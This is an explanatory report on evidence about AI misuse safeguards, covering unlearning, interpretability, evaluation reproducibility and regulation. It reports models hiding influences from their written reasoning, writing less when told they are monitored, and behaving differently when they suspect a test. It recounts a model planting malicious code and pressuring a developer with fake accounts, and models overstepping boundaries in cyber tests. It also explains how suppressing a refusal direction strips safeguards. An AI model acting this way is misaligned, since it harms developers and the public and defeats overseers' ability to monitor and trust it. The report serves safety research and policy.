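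The same uncertainty affects unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The developer usually trains the model to do badly on one subject while keeping its other abilities, then tests it with multiple-choice questions. If each question has four options, a score near 25 per cent suggests that the knowledge is gone, but a model that still has the knowledge and has only learned to avoid the right answers would also score low.

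Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way to test whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights or only hides it. They retrained models on some of the facts the models had supposedly unlearned, then asked about the rest. They chose facts that were independent of one another, so that learning one would not help a model guess another. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

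Research on neurons, the small units that make up part of each layer, supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models from which other researchers had tried to remove hazardous hacking knowledge. Both authors are at Anthropic, Shone through its fellowship programme. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods that also worked on new questions seemed to act like a backdoor, a special response that certain inputs trigger. If so, a hazardous topic makes the model perform badly, but the model still contains the knowledge.

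Filtering the training data works better because the model never learns the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers removed documents about dangerous biology before training and found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models this material by training them on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far longer than models protected by methods applied after training.

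The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering does little against a user who already has the right document or gives the model a search tool. The tested models were also small, and a much larger model may infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

Researchers can't yet confirm from a model's internals that it lacks a piece of knowledge. If they can extract a fact from the activations, the model holds it in some form, but a failed attempt may only mean that they examined the wrong layer or used too simple a probe. The best available evidence that the knowledge is absent is still a behavioural test, in which people try hard to retrain the model to produce it and measure how much work that takes.

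### Sparse autoencoders and readable neurons

Researchers would need to know what makes a model refuse in order to predict whether a safeguard will hold against a request no one has tried. Probes don't reveal this, because a probe can detect something in the activations that has no effect on the answer.

One approach is to work out what each neuron does. Early attempts were discouraging because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them in overlapping combinations.

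A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate these combinations. It converts an activation vector into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. During training, the software adjusts the autoencoder to make this total as small as possible:

loss = (difference between original and rebuilt vector)² + λ × (sum of feature values)

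The first part rewards accurate rebuilding, the second pushes most features towards zero, and λ controls the balance between them. In 2023 Anthropic researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, some of which responded to recognisable subjects such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

This raised hopes of finding a feature for harmful intent that would also work on unfamiliar requests. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that an ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. No single autoencoder feature came close. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, and training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap with the probe. The autoencoder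 doesn't rebuild the activations perfectly, so it may lose some of the information that a probe uses. The team then gave work on autoencoders a lower priority.

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped establish the older view, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats these two "poles" separately. A preliminary audit of the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B suggests that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable even by the most generous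 measure.

The two figures come from different models and methods, and Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent depends on what counts as one job. But another group has found something similar. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) measures what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron, for example, responds to two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but it adds the name "John" for both.

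A model can still be hard to explain when its individual neurons are readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that one model predicted text almost as well with only its most active neurons, about 8 per cent of those tested. A reply on LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fragment fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest still needed about 20 times as many neurons because it has so many more in total. Explaining a single refusal would therefore mean accounting for far more neurons in the larger model.

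It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to the leading commercial models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work and expects at least some of it to carry over to models with unpublished designs, but points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether it does.

Neurons are so far a useful tool for studying misuse, but not the best way to detect it. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had trained into a model. A probe can do this only if its maker already knows what to look for.

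Researchers can partly explain why models refuse requests. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusals depended largely on a single pattern in the activations. When they suppressed the pattern, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. These experiments show that the pattern causes refusals, which a probe can't show. But developers can't use the finding to predict which untried requests will fail to produce the pattern, and it is as useful for stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model as for strengthening them.

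### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is part of the output, so reading it is not the same as inspecting the internal calculation. It is still better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards, because the model calculates its answer partly from that reasoning. If the reasoning describes a request as an attempt to build a weapon and the model helps anyway, an investigator learns that the model had classified the request as dangerous before it answered.

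A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been tracking whether this evidence is getting better or worse. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the means of overseeing AI were likely to change. In December the institute reported on its tests since then, and its main finding was that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the technical report,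 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the results in more detail. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. A model with this ability could also work out part of a harmful answer without leaving a record. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only under explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

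Developers report similar changes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them a program was monitoring them, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors. Written reasoning can still expose misuse, especially in long tasks that a model can't complete without writing out its reasoning. But a monitor that finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning gives less assurance than it did a year ago.

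### Models that suspect a test

The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they believe someone is monitoring them. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect on behaviour by examining the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and an AI judge scored how strongly the internal signs of test awareness were connected to what the model did. The judge connected these signs to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's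 transcripts, 36 per cent of Opus 5.5's and 32 per cent of Opus 5's. The 43 and 96 per cent figures don't conflict, because they come from different tests and measure different things.

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That is the figure a safety assessor most needs. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 90 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs, the developer will measure a refusal rate of 98.6 per cent. If it hardly ever suspects a test in ordinary use, it will answer about 10 per cent of real harmful requests, roughly seven times the share the test found.

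O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes two ways a model could look less dangerous than it is, by underperforming on tests of ability or by acting more cooperatively than usual. But a model that thinks a scenario is imaginary may also look more dangerous than it is, by doing things it would refuse to do in reality. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its developer. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people.

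Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation isn't real. That seems right, since the model was wrong about this at least once, when its target was a real person. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested.

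Interpretability offers a way to settle such disputes. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran its tests again. Misbehaviour increased in some of them, which suggests that test awareness had made the model look somewhat better behaved. The method depends on finding the right patterns, and suppressing them may also disrupt something else, but no purely behavioural test can compare the model with and without test awareness so directly.

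### Whether behavioural tests are enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that companies should not deploy very powerful AI without understanding how it works. For misuse, the argument is mainly that an assessor who understood why a model refuses requests could predict how it would respond to ones that no tester had tried. This argument has become stronger now that models often identify prompts as possible tests.

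People who trust behavioural tests can reply that nobody has this understanding yet, while tests already find serious failures. The GAO's staff obtained attack plans from four leading platforms without needing to know why the safeguards had failed. An explanation of a model's internals is also only a hypothesis until somebody checks it against the model's behaviour. Even the success of probes partly supports this side, because developers choose and calibrate probes by measuring their errors, without knowing exactly what they detect.

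Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, took a position between these two in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that neither testing nor interpretability can give high confidence on its own, and that interpretability is best used as one of several layers of defence. The evidence since then mostly supports him. Tests are usually enough to show that a safeguard fails. They can't show that it will hold against everything an attacker might try, especially if the model behaves differently when tested. Interpretability can't show that either, but it can reveal hidden behaviour or awareness of being tested that ordinary testing would miss.

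Google DeepMind's work on long prompts is a small example of how testing and understanding the mechanism each help. Tests showed that the simple probe missed 99 per cent of attacks in long prompts. Because the engineers understood how averaging dilutes the score, they could design a probe that caught 97 per cent of those attacks, even though they had trained it only on short prompts. But a probe that looks for the highest score has a million chances to raise a false alarm in a text of a million words. Tests also showed that one of the alternative designs flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long prompts.

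## Why outsiders often cannot repeat a developer's safety tests

Most figures on how well filters and probes work in commercial products come from the companies that built them. Developers describe their safety tests in model reports, also called system cards, but these rarely contain enough detail for an outside team to reproduce the results.

### What a second team would need

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. The standard covers seven kinds of detail that a second team would need to repeat a test.

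| Detail | What goes wrong without it | Why it is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The second team may test a different model | Developers test early versions, update models under the same name and retire old ones |
| Safeguards in force | A low score may mean that a filter worked, not that the model lacked the ability | Versions without safeguards are too dangerous to share widely |
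| Questions | Nobody can tell what the test measured | The questions may be dangerous, or may leak into training data |
| Elicitation (prompts, tools, repeated attempts) | A weaker effort makes the model look less able | The details could help attackers or competitors |
| Grading rules | The same answers can get different scores | The answer key may contain the dangerous information |
| Number of runs | Random variation can look like a real change | Often an oversight, since one sentence would cover it |
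| Human baseline | A score of 40 per cent could be better or worse than an expert's | Experts are expensive to recruit, and some reports omit scores that others have published |

Some of the gaps arise because developers write model reports to tight commercial deadlines, often with several teams contributing. Outside evaluators also omit details. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, a reader had to ask which version it had tested. Lucas Sato of METR replied that it was "gpt-5-thinking" and agreed that it would have been good to specify this.

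### Three model reports compared with the standard

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which range from the threat a test is meant to measure to how the developer interpreted the result. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no more than 23 apply to a typical test. A report partly meets a criterion if it gives the minimum information, and fully meets it if it also gives most of the recommended extras. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers only how well a developer documents a test, so a badly designed test can still score well.

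*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied 23 criteria to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those 16 were fully met by one or more. None of the reports met the other seven.

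The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, and no report documented any single test that well. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

The seven unmet criteria include some of the most important for a second team trying to repeat the tests. No report gave an example question. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether these tested memory for facts or the ability to plan. No report fully described how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, and none stated in advance what combination of results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Without that information, a second team could get a different score and still not know whether it contradicted the developer's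 conclusion.

Reed and two colleagues, who made the comparison, also helped write STREAM, and they accept that other people might score the reports differently. To limit this problem, two of them scored most of the tests separately, all three discussed the disagreements, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. The companies could not have been following STREAM, because it came out after their reports. The three researchers chose developers whose reports were among the most detailed, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse.

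### A tie that disappeared

One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, created by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In it, a model has to work out what has gone wrong with a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer from several, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. This suggests that the newer model was no better at virology.

SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which a model has to identify every correct answer. This time o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35.

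A harder version can reveal a difference by magnifying it. Suppose each question contains five statements, and a model gets credit only if it judges all five correctly. A model that is right about each statement 81 per cent of the time will score 0.81<sup>5</sup>, or about 35 per cent. If it improves by four points on each statement, to 85 per cent, its score rises by nine points, to about 44 per cent.

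OpenAI said which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. But readers of the o3 report had no warning that the easier version might hide an improvement. Chance may also have contributed to the tie, and readers could not judge whether it had because the report gave no labelled confidence interval for this test. A second team that used SecureBio's version would have got 44 per cent instead of 59, and might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated.

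The Gemini report gave confidence intervals for its version of the test but no human scores, and it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. This comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

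### Reports in 2026

Reed and colleagues asked for more comparisons of this kind, but nobody seems to have published one for 2026 reports. The nearest equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, and OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and used a wider range of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades don't show whether anyone could repeat a particular test, because a company can test its models thoroughly and document the tests badly.

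Some 2026 reports at least warn readers about the problem. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that its policies, graders and questions change over time, so readers should generally not compare the new scores with those in older system cards. It reran the previous model on the latest tests and put both sets of results in one table. That makes comparing the two models fairer, but someone who runs the current test on an older model still shouldn't expect to get the score OpenAI originally published.

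*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer checklist, addresses some of this. Developers who follow it explain how the prompts, temperature and type of access affect comparisons between models, and say where to find the current version of the report. Like STREAM, it is voluntary.

### Which reasons for secrecy are good ones

Developers have two good reasons to withhold parts of a misuse test. Some questions and answers would help an attacker, especially in biology. Published questions can also end up in the data that developers use to train their next models, which inflates later scores. A model that would normally answer 40 of a test's 100 questions correctly will score about 52 per cent if it has memorised the answers to 20 of them, because it will get those 20 right and about 32 of the other 80.

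Neither reason justifies withholding everything. A developer can publish one sample question with the name of the pathogen removed, as OpenAI did in an earlier study. One question gives attackers little help and does not spoil the rest of the test. The developer can also safely publish the number of questions, the number of runs and the exact name of the model.

Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some information because it would be useful to malicious actors, and other information, such as details of computing and training, because it is commercially sensitive. These reasons can overlap. A prompting method that draws out a model's full ability could help an attacker or help a competitor build a better product. If a developer withholds such a method without giving a reason,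 outsiders can't tell whether it was concerned about misuse or competition.

The best-documented recent case of competitive secrecy comes from a study of research speed rather than misuse, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the study and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

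Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That could help safety, since faster competition leaves everyone less time for testing, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business.

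METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But readers can't reassess the hidden evidence, and METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. The main public measurement, based on benchmark scores, gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, but other analyses of the same kind of data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

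METR's access was still useful to the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that a figure above two was plausible. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out this difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

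Some outside assessments involve less redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### Giving evaluators more access

Developers that can't publish everything can show more of it to selected outsiders. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including the one before.

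| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Send prompts and read answers and written reasoning, including from versions without safeguards | Train the model further and see the probability of each word | See all the activations and test the filters directly |
| Information | System prompt, list of safeguards, outline of the training topics | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
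| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Evaluators have often had less access than Level 1. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but usually not to design new ones or repeat those that go wrong. METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September after ten business days of access, half the Level 1 minimum. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit the text, though METR approved the final wording.

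Companies differ in how long they let outside evaluators test a model before release. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that the longest access OpenAI had given an evaluator was two to three weeks, compared with three to five weeks for Google DeepMind and more than five for xAI. But Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators, so the public could not tell who had used the extra time or how well they had used it.

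Giving outsiders more access has drawbacks. Someone who can see word probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's design, and someone who tests the filters learns where they are weak. Developers need staff to supervise the evaluators, and a long evaluation can delay a release. If the developer changes the model during those 20 days, the evaluators will have tested something slightly different from what the public gets.

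Evaluators also become targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

The tests can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had acted beyond the intended boundaries during recent cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners. Another team repeating such a test needs good containment as well as the right questions.

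### Placing assessors inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can see how staff ran a test and ask them about it. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members who use company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. But the November assessment showed that evaluators who are free to publish their conclusions may still have to leave out much of the evidence.

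OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms for Apollo Research, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

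Another of the four, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. In January, Charnock and colleagues found no case in which a developer had given outside evaluators full access to the internals of a closed model. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an independent check.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The agreements also have limited relevance to misuse, because the first assessments mostly concern whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, not whether customers can get dangerous help from them.

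Embedded assessors can reproduce a developer's result in the strict sense, but nobody outside can then check the assessors' work. They also depend on the company for future access. METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes one source of pressure but not this dependence. Its record suggests that it is willing to criticise a company that gives it access. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

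### Letting a third party vouch for a result

Under STREAM, a developer that can't publish a dangerous detail can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the model report. This is cheaper than placing assessors inside the company and keeps the detail from attackers. The statement's value depends on what the body did, since rerunning a test gives much stronger evidence than reading a description of it and finding it reasonable.

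In one METR evaluation, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful to METR, but the public had only OpenAI's word for what those results showed.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on private judgement about the risk of losing control of AI while the science is so new. There are no settled ways to measure this risk, and few precise claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If the evidence is public, more experts can find mistakes and improve the methods.

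The objection is weaker for a biology test with fixed questions and a clear scoring rule, because a third party can run the test and see whether it gets the same score. But deciding what that score means for the risk of an attack still takes judgement, and readers can't evaluate that judgement without knowing the questions.

### Releasing hazardous data under control

In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team, Wittmann and colleagues, published a paper in *Science* on whether the software that screens DNA orders could recognise harmful AI-redesigned proteins. Other scientists needed the data to check the results, but the full data could also have helped someone evade screening.

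The researchers therefore gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that sorts it into tiers by hazard. Applicants say who they are, where they work and why they want the material. IBBIS experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. An endowment pays for the scheme. The plan also allows material to be made public once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

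A similar body could hold the questions, grading rules and full transcripts from AI safety tests. Any qualified team could then apply for access, not just those invited by the developer. The main drawbacks are delay and dependence on the gatekeeper, who may turn away a good researcher from an unfamiliar institution or approve a malicious one with excellent credentials.

The arrangement works well for data because a dataset stays the same, but commercial models change. If the developer has withdrawn a model, a second team can't repeat a test on it, even with all the right questions. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend stable access to models even after newer ones have replaced them. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but storing a model doesn't give outsiders a way to use it. Keeping every old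 model running would tie up expensive processors, and older versions may have weaker safeguards. A developer could reduce both problems by restarting an old model only when an approved evaluator asks for it.

### Models that anyone can test and nobody can recall

Open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties. Anyone can keep an exact copy, run it with or without safeguards, train it further to see what it can do, and examine its activations. Nobody can withdraw the copy or change it without the tester knowing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations and labels most of the work on OpenAI and Anthropic models "partnership", and the work on DeepSeek and Qwen models "no company involvement". Much of the research on refusals and unlearning described earlier used open-weight models for this reason.

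Even outsiders who can download a model's weights can't reproduce the developer's published safety score if the developer used private questions and an undisclosed grader. They can still run their own tests.

The freedom that open weights give outside testers also helps attackers. If an outside team publishes a serious weakness in an open-weight model, it warns the public but also shows attackers what to look for. The developer can release an update, but it can't recall old copies or make people replace them.

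Supporters of open release reply that a new model adds little danger if people can already download one that is nearly as capable. That may be true of many individual releases, but as with uplift, comparing each model only with the last can hide a trend. Their stronger argument is that hosted models leave the public dependent on what the developer reports. The redactions in METR's November assessment show how much of the evidence a company can keep private even when it has invited an evaluator.

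Outside tests of an open-weight model are most useful before its release, while the developer can still add safeguards or keep the weights private. At that stage outsiders need the developer's permission, as they do with a closed model. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of independent evaluators for Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, both open-weight models. METR published an evaluation of R1 in March 2025, about six weeks after DeepSeek released the weights.

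## What regulators can do with evidence that is hard to explain or repeat

Regulators have to act on much the same incomplete evidence as outside researchers, although the law sometimes lets them demand more. How much they need depends on the kind of rule they are enforcing. A law can ban an output, require tests before release, require companies to disclose what they know, or make them pay after harm occurs.

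| Approach | What someone has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Banning an output | The system produced prohibited material, or readily would | The EU ban on sexual image tools |
| Requiring tests before release | The system is safe enough, before anyone has misused it | Licensing of medicines |
| Requiring disclosure | The company published and reported what the law requires | California's SB 53 |
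| Liability after harm | The company was at fault, and its fault caused the injury | A negligence lawsuit |

### One outbreak under four kinds of law

In an invented case, someone with basic laboratory training spends several weeks asking a commercial chatbot for help with growing a dangerous bacterium, then releases the bacterium in an office building. Twelve people fall ill and two die. Police recover the conversations from the attacker's laptop. Before launching the model, the developer had reported that it refused 995 of 1,000 dangerous questions. The developer has since withdrawn that version, and nobody can explain why the model helped this user.

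Under a **ban** on dangerous biological advice, the conversations are strong evidence. Nobody has to reproduce an answer to prove that the chatbot gave it, and a court can rule against the company without knowing why the model answered. It is harder to decide whether the advice was illegal, because a vaccine maker might need the same information. If the law also required the output to be reproducible, as the EU's ban does for general image generators, investigators would have to get similar advice from the chatbot again, which they can't do if that version no longer runs.

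A law that requires **tests before release** depends on a prediction of how a model will behave, which is much harder to supply. Suppose the law allows only models that refuse at least 99 per cent of dangerous questions. In the developer's test, a model refuses 99.5 per cent and passes. An outside laboratory then writes 1,000 questions of its own, and the model fails because it refuses only 970. At the developer's rate, it would have answered about five of them rather than 30. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference, but the regulator can't tell what caused it without the developer's questions and grading rules.

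Even if the two results agreed, the tests might not have included any wording like the attacker's. To predict how the model would respond to that wording, the regulator would need to know why the model refuses requests, which interpretability methods can't yet show.

**Disclosure** rules can be enforced with much weaker evidence. The regulator checks whether the company published its methods, reported its results honestly and told the authorities about the attack, but does not have to decide whether 99.5 per cent was good enough. It is easy to prove that a report is missing but harder to prove that one is misleading, because if a new test gives 97 per cent, the company can reply that the model or the test has changed. The company may also have complied with every requirement, in which case the law gave the victims no direct protection.

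In a **liability** case, the victims' families have to show that the attacker would probably have failed without the chatbot. Some American courts have faced a similar problem with chemicals suspected of causing disease, and have looked for studies in which exposure more than doubled the risk. Applied to uplift, the reasoning uses the risk ratio:

share of successes due to AI = 1 − (1 ÷ risk ratio)

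Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and AI accounts for more than half of the successes only when the ratio is above 2. The pooled estimate from the 2025 laboratory trial was about 1.4, which gives a share of 29 per cent, so the families would lose. But the estimate's range ran from below 1 to 2.62, and the top of that range gives a share of 62 per cent, so the trial is compatible with either verdict.

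The conversations may be better evidence than any average, because they show what this attacker didn't know and what the chatbot supplied. The families would also have to prove fault, perhaps by showing that the company had left out a filter its competitors used. They could do that without explaining how the model works internally.

### What the EU Code asks of a safety test

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce any "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. A separate, voluntary Code of Practice sets out one detailed way to meet these duties. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still satisfy the Act by other means. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, notes that the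 Code informs how the European Commission judges those alternatives.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's safety rules, includes an appendix on how signatories should evaluate their models.

| | What the Code asks for | What a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results as accurate as possible within the test, without flaws in the method | Use large samples, repeat runs, keep test questions out of the training data |
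| External validity | Results that are a good guide to behaviour outside the test | Document how the test differs from real use |
| Reproducibility | Consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | Have a third party reproduce the test, or give the materials securely to the EU's AI Office |
| Elicitation | Effort that at least matches what the relevant attackers could manage, and that limits the model's chance to hide its abilities | Add tools, computing time, better prompts or further training |
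| Outside evaluators | Tests by qualified people with no financial or management ties to the company | Give them enough access, information and time |

The whole appendix is voluntary in that no company has to sign the Code. For signatories, the middle column is a commitment, while the methods for showing validity and reproducibility are only examples. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. It can also go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

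Under the Code, a company can support its claim that a test is reproducible by giving its materials to the AI Office alone, so a test may count as reproducible even though no university could repeat it. This is a sensible way to handle dangerous questions, but it protects the public only if the Office has the staff to rerun the tests or at least examine them closely.

The Code doesn't require a company to explain why its model refuses or complies. It lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk. It also mentions a model's written reasoning as one way to support a test's validity, provided the reasoning represents the model's "inner workings". The AI Security Institute's findings suggest that this condition is becoming harder to meet.

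Signatories also have to explain serious incidents. In the invented outbreak, a signatory would have to send a first report within ten days of learning that its model was involved in a death. It would later have to add a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. The company could probably identify the filter that missed the request, but not explain why the model answered it.

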